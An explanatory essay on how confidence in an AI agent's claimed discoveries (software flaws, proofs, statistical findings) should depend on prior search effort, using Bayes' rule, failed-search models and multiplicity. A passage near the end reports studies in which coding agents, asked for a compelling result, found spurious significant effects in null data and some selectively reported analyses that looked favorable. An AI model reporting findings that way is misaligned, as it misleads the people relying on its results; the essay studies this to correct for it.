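# How an AI's confidence in its own discoveries should depend on how thoroughly others have searched

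## What can be wrong with a claimed discovery?

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools like a compiler or a web search. Companies and individuals now use agents to look for new things, such as a proof of an open conjecture, a flaw in a piece of software or a profitable trade. Often the agent looks where capable people have already looked. If the discovery were real, one of them might well have found it, so the fact that none of them reported it is evidence against the agent's claim. How much this lowers the probability that the claim is true depends on who searched, how hard and with what tools.

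AI systems have reported both false and real flaws in software that experts had searched for decades. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including reviewers told to attack the claim, unanimously endorsed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test on real software showed that the flaw did not exist. Seven months later, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated run that validated 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system, each of which could let an ordinary user gain an administrator's powers.

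### Two reports with the same text

Suppose an agent sends out two bug reports. In the first, it claims that a function in an image-reading library writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, an error that can let an attacker crash the program or take it over. Experts have audited this library for twenty years. In the second, the agent claims to have found a similar flaw in a program released last week. In both, it names the faulty line, traces the bad value through the code and proposes a repair, so a reader who didn't know which program each report was about could not tell them apart.

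The two claims still deserve different confidence, because the reader also knows how much each program has been searched. Hardly anyone except the author has had a chance to find such errors in the new program, while auditors, users and automatic tools have had twenty years to find them in the old one, and its maintainers have fixed those that turned up. That leaves fewer real flaws for the agent to find in the old program, but just as many chances to report one that isn't there.

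### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability we give a claim before counting the evidence offered for it. The agent's hit rate is the probability that it reports a flaw when there is one, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a flaw when there is none. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a medical test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, it is the rate at which sick patients test positive divided by the rate at which healthy patients do. For the agent's report of a flaw, it is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate.

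Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% makes odds of 1 to 4. In this form Bayes' rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten functions of the relevant kind contains such a flaw in the new program, and one in 200 does in the old one. If the agent has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 4% in both, its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.04 = 20.

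- New program: prior odds of 1 to 9, times 20, give 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%.
- Old program: prior odds of 1 to 199, times 20, give 20 to 199, a probability of about 9%.

Counting gives the same answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 functions in the new program have the flaw. The agent reports 80 of them and raises 36 false alarms among the 900 sound functions, so about 69% of its reports are correct. In the old program, five of 1,000 functions have the flaw. The agent reports four of them and raises about 40 false alarms, so about 9% of its reports are correct. These numbers are invented, and they assume the agent has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate in both programs. Flaws that survived twenty years of auditing are probably harder to see, which would lower the agent's hit rate in the old program and bring the share of correct reports below 9%.

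Someone who concludes from the factor of 20 alone that the old-program report is probably right commits the base-rate fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that mistake to a confusion between how much a piece of evidence changes the probability of a belief and how probable the belief is afterward. Separating the two is also useful in practice, because a maintainer and the agent's owner may disagree about how many flaws remain in the old program and still agree about the likelihood ratio, which they can measure by planting flaws in code and counting what the agent reports.

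Where records exist, the starting estimate can be the base rate, which is the share of similar past claims that turned out to be right. A base rate for the agent's own past reports already includes the fact that the agent reported something. If 9% of its reports on old programs proved right, the next such report has a 9% chance of being right before anybody reads it. Multiplying by 20 again would count the same evidence twice. After that, only evidence that distinguishes this report from the agent's others should change the estimate.

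Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often claims are right, so claims given 70% are right about 70% of the time. In the example, the agent produces about 160 reports on the two programs together, of which 84 are right. If it gave every report a confidence of 53%, it would be calibrated over the whole batch, but much too sure of its reports on the old program and too doubtful of those on the new one. To be calibrated on each program separately, it has to take account of search effort, which is how much competent searching each program has already received.

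### What convincing text is worth

A well-argued report can make up for a low prior only if false claims rarely come with equally good arguments. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) work this out in *Phantom Evidence* for pictures that a generative model reconstructs from a person's brain activity. Suppose a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so it is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A harder test is whether the reconstruction can be used to identify the image the person saw from among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, passing has a likelihood ratio of 90. The table applies these ratios to the two programs, with each row counting one kind of evidence alone.

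| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New program (prior 10%) | Old program (prior 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about as convincing for false claims as for true ones | 1.06 | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| The agent's report, at the rates assumed above | 20 | 69% | 9% |
| A test that 90% of true claims pass and 1% of false ones | 90 | 91% | 31% |

Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that language models push ordinary reports towards the first row because training rewards output that people find plausible, and that truth counts only where someone builds checking into the process.

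Bug reports partly support this. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 reports from 101 open-source projects. About 51% of the reports that involved AI were of high quality, meaning they gave maintainers the information needed to investigate, compared with 34% of the others. But within the same project and quarter, the share of reports that maintainers confirmed did not differ significantly between the two groups. Using AI to write the report made no detectable difference to validity, while reports that used AI to reproduce the failure had 2.25 times the odds of being valid. Across the whole collection, complete reports were still more likely to be valid than middling ones, but most were written without AI by people, for whom a complete report takes work.

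### Four ways to fail

So far, a wrong report has meant a report of a flaw that does not exist. A claimed discovery can also have other problems, and the image library can illustrate them all.

- The claim is false. The agent sees a function copy 300 bytes into a space for 256 and overlooks that every caller rejects input longer than 256.
- The claim is true but already known. The function does overflow, but another researcher reported it on Tuesday, and the repair is in a version that the agent has not read.
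- The claim is true but answers a misread question. The maintainers want flaws that a hostile image file can trigger. The agent proves that the function fails when a programmer passes it a negative size, which the manual forbids.
- The claim is true but worthless or unusable. The overflow is real, new and of the right kind, in code for a processor that nobody has made since the 1990s and that no current version of the library includes. A trader's equivalent is a price gap smaller than the cost of trading on it.

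Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports on a study by the company Echo in which three models produced 446 findings in three open-source projects. Removing repeats, findings in code that no attacker could reach, documented behaviour and false positives left 121 potential issues.

Heavy earlier searching makes a claimed discovery more likely to be false or already known. As searchers find real flaws and maintainers repair them, false alarms make up a larger share of what the agent reports. Searchers also record what they find, so after twenty years of searching, a flaw still open in the old program may already be in someone's notes, a private report or an unreleased repair.

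Suppose that half of the real flaws the agent finds in the old program are already known, compared with one in 20 in the new program. Out of 100 reports on the old program, about 91 are false, four or five are true but known, and four or five are new. Counting both false and known reports as errors, the probability of error is about 95%. If the agent then runs the program and produces the crash, that all but rules out a false claim. The chance of a new discovery rises to about 95% for the new program but only to 50% for the old one, because a crash looks the same whether or not somebody has already reported the flaw. Only a novelty check, a search of earlier work for the same result, can reduce the remaining risk of error, and it would have caught few of the 91 false reports.

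Search effort also bears, less directly, on the other two failures. An easy answer to a question that defeated many experts suggests that the agent answered an easier question. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) graded an agent's answers to open mathematical problems and found that 50 of the 63 technically correct ones missed the intended meaning. Searchers also tend to find the serious things first. Stenberg (2026), who maintains the data-transfer program curl, observes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that new findings tend to be less serious.

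### What an AI agent changes

All of this would hold for a human researcher's claims. The first difference with AI agents is cost. Stenberg quotes the company Contrast Security on a scan of a large business application that cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time for each, reviewing them cost $128,000. Each claim therefore cost about nine cents to make and $36 to judge. When a detailed report took an expert days, the report itself was some evidence that the flaw was real, since few people would spend that long on a flaw they had not confirmed. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, concludes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the scarce resource is now the ability to tell which potential issues are real.

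Claims that cost little to produce can still be correct. OpenAI's run that found 948 Linux flaws cost $1.2 million, including validation, or about $1,270 per flaw. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau on reports to the Linux kernel's security list. The list had received perhaps ten a week the year before, and the increase was only AI "slop". By April 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, and most were correct. The share of reports that are correct in one year can therefore be a very poor guide to the next.

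Agents also search in many copies at once. Suppose the owner runs ten copies on the same function and forwards a report if any of them raises an alarm. If the copies err independently, the probability that at least one raises a false alarm on a sound function is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%, while at least one almost always catches a real flaw. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 20 to 3. The probability that the report is correct falls from 9% to about 1.5% for the old program and from 69% to 25% for the new one, although the recipient reads the same text. With 17 copies, a sound function is as likely as not to produce a report. Knowing how many copies raised the alarm would help a great deal if they erred independently, but the 80 agents that agreed on the OpenSSL flaw suggest that they may not.

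Copies of the same AI also tend to find the same real flaws. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reproduces a post in which Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". The kernel's documentation notes that such reports often arrive on the same day. So even a program released last week can have a high risk of duplicates if a thousand people have already run the same agent on it. Models from different makers may overlap much less. Mitchell reports that in the Echo study, only one of the 121 issues was found by all three models, and 100 came from a single model.

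Failed attempts often go unreported, a problem older than AI. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, imagines a study of 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect a disease. If the study detects a real effect 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 12, so a positive result raises the chance that a variant affects the disease from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run the study and one announces a positive result, he puts the chance at 1.5 in 10,000, though his own formula gives about 2.5. Readers who see only the announcement can't make this correction, because they don't know how many teams tried.

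Without a record of agents' failed attempts, readers can't tell how many attempts a success took, and a problem can look neglected when agents may have failed at it a thousand times the month before. Feng and colleagues published their failures along with their successes, on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. Of the 200 answers they could grade, 13 were useful, a base rate of 6.5% that readers could not have calculated from the successes alone.

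## How do other people's failed searches change the odds?

In the image-library example, the assumed share of functions with a relevant flaw was one in ten for the new program and one in 200 for the old one. A simple model of searching connects the two figures by starting with the odds for unexamined code and lowering them for each search that found nothing.

### The failed-search formula

The detectability of a flaw, d, is the probability that one earlier searcher would have found and disclosed it if it were there. Suppose an expert examines a function and reports nothing. If the function is sound, the expert was bound to report nothing (ignoring false alarms). If the function has the flaw, the expert had a probability of 1 − d of missing it or keeping quiet. The likelihood ratio of the silence is therefore 1 − d, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it. Each further expert who searches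 independently, with the same detectability, multiplies them by 1 − d again:

odds after n failed searches = odds before × (1 − d)ⁿ

If the odds start even and d = 0.2, one failure lowers them to 0.8 to 1, a probability of 44%. Ten failures lower the probability to 9.7%, and twenty lower it to 1.1%. In the image library, where the odds start at 1 to 9, about fourteen failures lower the probability from 10% to the 0.5% assumed for the old program.

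To know how far failed searches lower the odds that a flaw is real, we need both the number of searchers and d, the chance that each would have found it if it were real. Three experts with d = 0.5 lower the odds to 12.5% of their starting value, about as far as ten experts with d = 0.2. A hundred casual readers with d = 0.01 lower them only to 37%.

### The search for Air France Flight 447

Bayesian search theory, which American operations researchers began to develop during the Second World War to hunt submarines, is based on the same rule. *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957) is the last of three papers on it, which drew on a confidential report. A planner divides the search area into cells, gives each cell a probability of holding the lost object, and estimates how likely a given amount of effort is to find the object if it is there. When a search fails, the object becomes less likely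 to be in the cells that were searched and more likely to be in the others. For a claimed discovery, one cell is "it does not exist". No search can cover that cell, so every failed search makes it more probable.

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. After searches in 2009 and 2010 failed, the French accident investigators asked a team led by Lawrence Stone, a specialist in search theory, to work out where the wreck probably was. As Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, the team drew 75,000 possible locations within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position, with more locations where a crash was more likely. For each failed search, they multiplied each location's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1.

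Some failed searches counted more than others. Aircraft and ships searched for almost six days before finding any floating debris. The team thought a properly working search would probably have found some sooner, so they assigned a 70% probability that this one had been ineffective for some unknown reason. Its failure could then reduce a point's weight by at most 30% before rescaling. Two sonar searches of the ocean floor, which had picked up objects as small as oil drums, counted for much more. The team gave them a 90% chance of detecting the wreck, so when they failed, it multiplied the weight of every point they had covered by 0.1.

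The hard case was a 31-day search in which ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders. The team estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and that the equipment would detect a working beacon 90% of the time. The ships therefore had a 92% chance of hearing at least one beacon if the two survived or failed independently, and a 72% chance if they survived or failed together. The team settled on 77%, so after the search failed, it multiplied the weight of every point within range by 0.23.

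They doubted this figure enough to draw a second map that assumed both beacons were dead. In April 2011, searchers found the wreck after one week, in an area that the ships had already covered but the second map rated as highly probable. A beacon recovered from the wreck gave no signal even with a charged battery. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observed that the searchers would have missed the wreck if they had ruled out the area already covered. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have calculated the probability of beacon failure and the location of the wreck together.

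Their point matters even more when searches repeat. Take a single beacon with an 80% chance of working, and ships that detect a working beacon on 90% of passes. One failed pass multiplies the odds that the aircraft is there by 0.28. Treating ten failed passes as independent would multiply the odds by 0.28¹⁰, or about three in a million. But none of the ten passes can detect a dead beacon, so the correct factor can't fall below 0.2. After the first few passes, another failure barely changes the odds and mostly confirms that listening for the beacon doesn't work.

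### When nobody knows how hard the thing is to find

For an open conjecture or an undiscovered flaw, d is usually unknown. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability that n searchers all miss a real flaw is then the average of (1 − d)ⁿ over all those values:

∫₀¹ (1 − d)ⁿ dd = 1 / (n + 1)

So n failures multiply the odds by 1/(n + 1). The table starts from even odds.

| Failed searches | Probability if d = 0.2 | Probability if d is unknown (uniform) |
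|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion | 1.0% |

The two assumptions nearly agree after ten failures. After a hundred they differ by a factor of about 50 million.

Flaws that survive many searches are hard to find. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, and each search has a 50% chance of finding each of the 500 easy ones and a 1% chance of finding each of the 500 hard ones. After twenty searches, almost certainly none of the easy flaws remain, but about 409 of the hard ones do. Someone who assumed every flaw had the average 25.5% chance of being found would expect only about three to remain.

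In the uniform case, a flaw that n searchers have missed has an average detectability of 1/(n + 2). The first searcher would have had a 1 in 2 chance of finding a real flaw, so the first failure halves the odds that there is one. The hundredth searcher would have had a 1 in 101 chance of finding a flaw that the first 99 missed, so the hundredth failure lowers the odds by about 1%. With d fixed at 0.2, every failure lowers the odds by 20%, however many came before.

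Progress in software testing slows in the same way. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson models each bug's chance of surviving as falling exponentially with testing, but at a different rate for each bug. Testers remove the easy bugs first, so over a long period the failure rate from the remaining bugs falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the amount of testing. Halving the failure rate therefore takes twice as much testing. Anderson traces the pattern to a 1985 study of IBM mainframes. In the uniform case, the chance that the next search succeeds falls faster, roughly as 1/n². If Anderson's pattern holds, real programs contain more very hard bugs than the uniform assumption allows, and a long run of failures is weaker evidence that the next search will fail than it would be in the uniform case.

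*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found an even slower decline in 35 bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Discoveries fell as about 1/t^0.4 after launch, so a program ten times as old still produced about 40% as many. This is weaker evidence about detectability, because t here is calendar time, the number of people searching changed, and companies kept adding code.

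### Adding the agent's claim

Now an agent reports the flaw that n earlier searchers failed to find. The following model is a simple illustration, not a result from the literature. It assumes even starting odds, a uniform distribution for d, and a 5% false-alarm rate for the agent. The remaining parameter is the agent's hit rate, which depends on how closely its search method resembles those of the earlier searchers.

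Suppose first that the agent is a searcher of the same kind. Whatever made the flaw hard for them makes it equally hard for the agent, so its hit rate on a flaw that escaped n of them is 1/(n + 2). Dividing by the false-alarm rate gives its report a likelihood ratio of 20/(n + 2), and the earlier failures have already multiplied the odds by 1/(n + 1):

posterior odds (same kind) = 20 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

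Now suppose that the agent searches in a new way and finds half of all real flaws, whether or not they were hard for its predecessors. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05 = 10 at any n:

posterior odds (new kind) = 10 / (n + 1)

| Earlier failures | Same kind of searcher | New kind of searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 91% |
| 3 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 13% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 9% |

With no earlier searches, the two agents deserve equal confidence. As failures accumulate, confidence in an agent of the same kind as the earlier searchers should fall for two reasons. The flaw is less likely to exist, and the agent is less likely to find it if it does. Its claim is no more likely to be right than wrong after three failures, while it takes nine for the same to be true of a new kind of searcher.

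After more than eighteen failures, the same-kind formula puts the agent's hit rate below its false-alarm rate, so a report makes a flaw less likely than silence would. This happens because the formula treats an agent as silent whenever it misses a real flaw. If the agent can also raise a false alarm in a function that has a real flaw elsewhere, then after 100 failures its report leaves a 1.2% chance that the function has some flaw. The chance that the agent has described a real flaw is still 0.2%.

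Searches that fail after a claim count the same as those that failed before it, because the calculation multiplies the same probabilities in any order. *Inferring extinction in North American and Hawaiian birds* describes how, in 2005, a brief sighting and a pixelated image led to an announcement that the ivory-billed woodpecker, feared extinct, had survived. Extensive searches afterward found none, and each failure lowered the odds that the bird in the picture was an ivory-bill.

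The bounty programs offer some evidence that real searchers have different kinds of skills. Maillart and colleagues found that individual researchers soon ran out of bugs in any one program, but that programs with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. They conclude that newcomers have skills that let them find bugs others missed. But the figures would look similar if programs with more bugs attracted more researchers, so they don't show how much each newcomer adds.

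### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the probability that the claim is right after 100 failed searches.

| Assumption | Same kind | New kind |
|---|---|---|
| Model as above | 0.2% | 9% |
| Prior odds of 1 to 9 instead of even | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5% | 1.9% | 50% |
| Hit rate of a new kind of searcher 5% instead of 50% | – | 1.0% |
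| d uniform between 0 and 0.2 | 1.0% | 33% |
| One real flaw in ten invisible to earlier searchers, d uniform for the rest | 0.2% | 52% |
| d fixed at 0.2 | about 1 in a billion | about 2 in a billion |

Fixing d lowers the odds by far the most, because it turns 100 failures into near-proof that nothing is there. The possibility of a blind spot has the opposite effect. If one real flaw in ten is invisible to everyone who looked before, as the wreck was to ships listening for dead beacons, no number of failures can lower the odds below a tenth of their starting value. The probability that a claim from a new kind of searcher is right then never falls below 50%. The blind spot doesn't raise the odds for claims from an agent that shares it, so an agent's owner first needs to ask whether the agent can see something that earlier searchers could not.

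The false-alarm rate comes next, and the owner can reduce it. Cutting it tenfold multiplies the odds by ten for either kind of searcher. The prior odds have just as direct an effect, but working harder can't improve them.

The model also assumes that the searchers worked independently given d, that each examined the whole function, and that the agent raises no more false alarms in well-searched code than elsewhere. If half of the hundred ran the same tool with the same settings, n should be much smaller. Estimating n and d for a real field is a separate problem.

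### More attempts, more false positives

Failed searches lower the odds that there is anything to find. Repeated attempts also weaken any claimed discovery, because they produce more false positives, a problem called multiplicity. Ioannidis's general formula shows that this effect is large even when the prior odds are reasonable, not only in extreme cases like his gene-variant example.

Let R be the odds, before any study, that an effect is real. Let α be the probability that a study reports an effect that isn't there, and β the probability that it misses a real one. If n teams test the same effect independently, at least one gets a positive result with probability 1 − βⁿ if the effect is real and 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ if it is not. The probability that the effect is real, given at least one positive result, is

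R(1 − βⁿ) / [R(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

Take R = 0.1, an error threshold of 5% and power (the hit rate, 1 − β) of 80%. With one team, a positive result is right 62% of the time. With ten teams, it is right 20% of the time. The extra teams raise the chance of detecting a real effect only from 80% to almost 100%, but raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to 40%. With fifty teams, a positive result is right 9.8% of the time, barely above the 9.1% probability that the effect was real before anyone studied it. Ioannidis concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields, where more teams compete.

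Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature*, called this conclusion a fallacy. They pointed out that the formula applies to a reader who knows only that at least one of n studies was positive, not to a single study. A positive study taken alone is as trustworthy in a crowded field as in an empty one, because other teams' work doesn't change its error rates. Confidence falls because of the evidence from the other studies, most of which found nothing. Ioannidis replied that his formula was correct for what it described, the chance that at least one study claims a finding. He wrote that in fields where many teams work in secret, they may publicize only their positive results, but that having many teams leads to genuine progress where all results are open and researchers combine them.

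The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what a reader usually knows. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extended the formula to cover several positive results. The table uses the same R, threshold and power throughout.

| What the reader knows about ten teams | Probability that the effect is real |
|---|---|
| One team, picked before any results came in, found it | 62% |
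| At least one found it | 20% |
| Exactly one found it and nine did not | about 1 in a million |
| At least three found it | 90% |

The third row combines multiplicity with the failed-search formula. Nine studies failed to find an effect that each would have detected 80% of the time if it were real, and together those failures far outweigh the single success. The 20% in the second row is higher only because the reader doesn't know how the other nine studies turned out, and several may have succeeded too. The last row assumes independent studies and full reporting. Actual replications have often gone worse. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

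Goodman and Greenland's broader criticism was that Ioannidis treats every result below the 5% threshold as equally strong. With 80% power, this gives every such result a likelihood ratio of 16. By their calculation, the ratio is at most 2.7 for a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) of exactly 0.05, and at most 99 for a p-value of 0.001. Ioannidis answered that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. The objection is a good reason to record how strong the result behind an agent's claim was, as well as that it was positive.

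### An agent's own repeated runs

A single agent can make as many attempts as all ten teams. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a rule of thumb for the number of independent attempts at which a false positive becomes more likely than not, which is 0.69 divided by the false-alarm rate. At a 5% rate, that is about 14 attempts. Correcting for the number of attempts can't fix leakage, where the answer has gotten into the data or the test, because the same contamination helps every attempt.

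The owner can count runs, but it is harder to count the analyses an agent tries within one run. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single honest test would have produced a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. It would take about 15 independent tests at the 5% threshold to reach 54%, and about 76 to reach 98%. With prior odds of 0.1, even if an agent never missed a real effect, its reported findings would be right only 16% of the time at the 54% rate and 9% at the 98% rate, almost the same as before the search.

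The prompt encouraged this, so the figures don't apply to an agent told in advance which test to run. Not all agents behaved alike on real data, either. Agents were given the data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favorable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis regardless of the result. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

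Readers can't see the search in the finished report either. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes agents that were given different personas and reached different, often opposite, conclusions from the same data. Independent AI reviewers approved the methods in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts approved them in 78%. Each analysis was defensible on its own, but the problem was how the agents had chosen it from the many they could have run.

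But an agent, unlike a human team, can start again with no memory of what it found, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure the selection. They take the analysis that the agent chose and run its code on many random subsamples of the data. They sort these into subsamples where the result looks at least as good as the original and subsamples where it looks worse. Then they restart the agent on some of each and count how often it picks the same analysis. Suppose the original p-value was 0.03, and the agent picks the analysis again in 60% of the favorable subsamples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is

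(0.03 × 0.6) / (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.2) = 0.085

and the finding is no longer significant. If the agent had picked the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would have stayed at 0.03. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to near 5%. It requires the agent to choose in a stable way, and it becomes expensive after a prompt as open as "find me something interesting", because the agent may rarely choose the same analysis twice.

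Both mechanisms apply when an agent searches a well-searched field many times. After ten failures, a claim from the new kind of searcher had a 48% chance of being right. Its owner might instead run ten copies and forward any alarm they raise. If the copies' false alarms are independent, the chance falls to 18% when they also find real flaws independently, and to 10% when they all find the same real flaws. If they all find the same real flaws and raise the same false alarms, the ten runs are equivalent to one and the chance stays at 48%.

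## Whose searches count, and how can they be counted?

The statement that experts have audited a library for twenty years gives neither of the numbers that the failed-search formula needs, the number of searchers n and the detectability d. It helps to break d into parts, because a searcher reports a flaw only after examining the right spot, recognizing the flaw and deciding to disclose it:

d = P(examines the spot) × P(recognizes the flaw there) × P(discloses it)

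Suppose fifty people have audited the image library. Each had a 10% chance of reading the flawed function closely, a 20% chance of recognizing the flaw if they read it, and an 80% chance of reporting the flaw if they recognized it. Then d, the chance that a given auditor would report the flaw, is 0.016. If none of the fifty reported one, the odds that the function has a flaw should be divided by about 2.2. Someone who assumed that every auditor had read every function closely would use a d of 0.16 and divide the odds by about 6,000.

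### What makes a search count

For a search to count, the searcher must be competent at the exact task. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven AI models look for unknown flaws in 12 components of the Windows kernel, and accepted a report only if they could reproduce the crash. The flaws in the accepted reports were in 154 functions. GLM 5.3 opened 113 of these functions but reported flaws in only 13, while Claude Opus 5 opened 90 and reported flaws in 52. Of the 110 findings that still crashed a Windows version nine months newer, 77 were in functions that another model had opened just as early without ever reporting a flaw there.

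A heavily searched field can also contain spots that few people or models have examined. On average, each model opened between 9% and 27% of a component's functions, so its failure to find a flaw is weak evidence about a function picked at random. It is stronger evidence about suspicious-looking code, because the models were three to seven times as likely to open a function in which some other model found a flaw. In mathematics, thousands of people may work in a field where hardly anyone has tried a particular problem, and "open" on a list of Paul Erdős's problems could just mean that the list's keeper knew of no solution.

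The reward for finding something affects how many people look and for how long. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a flaw that lets an ordinary user take over a machine and $500 for one that only crashes it. In the nine months that Kim and colleagues covered, Microsoft's updates stopped 54 of the models' 64 most severe findings, but only 20 of the 70 that just caused a crash. Other searchers may have concentrated on the valuable flaws, although Microsoft may also have known about the minor ones and left them for later.

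Some searchers earn more by keeping their findings secret. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from a private group whose customers wanted the flaws to stay secret. More than half were still unknown to the public when the study's data ended. Searching by a group like this makes it more likely that somebody already knows about a flaw, but the group's silence is no evidence that the flaw doesn't exist. A mathematician who proves a famous conjecture has strong reasons to publish, so silence from mathematicians is better evidence that nobody has found a proof.

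When failed searches go unreported, readers can't tell how many searches were made. Kim and colleagues reported the results of all 84 searches in their main comparison, so readers can see that six of the seven models found nothing in the Windows licensing component and the seventh found one flaw. Few fields keep such a record. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) recommend that people who use AI to find flaws publish how many targets and reports each result came from.

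A new tool can make old searches much less relevant. Lbath and colleagues compared ten years of public records. Where the age of the code is known, severe flaws at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Few records name the tool used, so the share due to AI is unknown, but earlier searchers clearly had a low chance of finding these flaws. The advantage of a new tool doesn't last. From January to October 2026 the records credited 10,326 different finders, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before. When a claim is made in the week of a tool's release, most earlier searches will have used older methods, but six months later thousands of people may have run the same tool on the same code.

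### Similar searchers count for less

Fifty auditors who took the same course will tend to miss the same flaws. The effective number of searchers is the number of independent searchers that would be as informative as the real, partly similar ones. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and their formula carries over:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

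Here ρ is the average correlation between two searchers' results on a real flaw. It is 0 if one searcher's failure has no bearing on another's, and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For 100 searchers with ρ = 0.1, the formula gives 100 / 10.9, or about 9.2. If d is 0.2 and the odds start even, 100 independent failures leave a probability of about 2 in 10 billion that the flaw exists, while 9.2 leave about 11%.

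| Searchers | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, going from 100 searchers to 1,000 adds less than one independent searcher.

This formula is exact for averages but only a rule of thumb for the chance that every searcher misses a flaw. In the earlier case, one real flaw in ten is invisible to all searchers. If each searcher finds any other flaw half the time, the correlation is 0.09, and the formula treats 100 searchers as equivalent to ten independent ones. Ten independent failures would multiply the odds of a flaw by 0.0025, but the correct factor is 0.1. The calculation therefore needs a separate term for a suspected blind spot.

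An estimate can also discount for the same correlation between searchers twice. Treating d as unknown and uniformly distributed already assumes a correlation of 1/3, because a flaw that is hard for one searcher to find is hard for them all. Anyone using that version of the failed-search formula should reduce n only for similarities in training, tools and places searched.

People can come to search in similar ways by watching one another. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, point out that anyone who followed two prominent researchers that year would have known to look for flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner. *X.js* (2026) examines security advisories for packages that run on Node.js, a platform for JavaScript programs. In 2026, 45% of the advisories concerned a type of flaw that maintainers had already patched in the same package, compared with at most 10% in any year through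 2024. Searchers who read an advisory and then look for similar flaws in the same package would produce this pattern, but so would programmers whose AI tools keep making the same mistake.

Repeated runs of one testing tool can be even more alike. If an analyzer always follows the same steps, a thousand runs on unchanged code count as one. A fuzzer, which feeds a program random inputs until something breaks, tries some new inputs each night, but it may never produce one that gets past a particular check. Google's fuzzing system for Chrome files its own bug reports, and Herr and colleagues had to remove cases from their data where it had "rediscovered" its own finds.

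### Copies of one model

Copies of a language model vary more than runs of a fixed analyzer, because the model chooses its words partly at random. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated runs help. They gave ten small models 95 known flaws to find, all first discovered by an AI system from their employer, AISLE. They told each model which files to examine and ran it four times. On average, one run found 68% of the flaws that the four runs found together.

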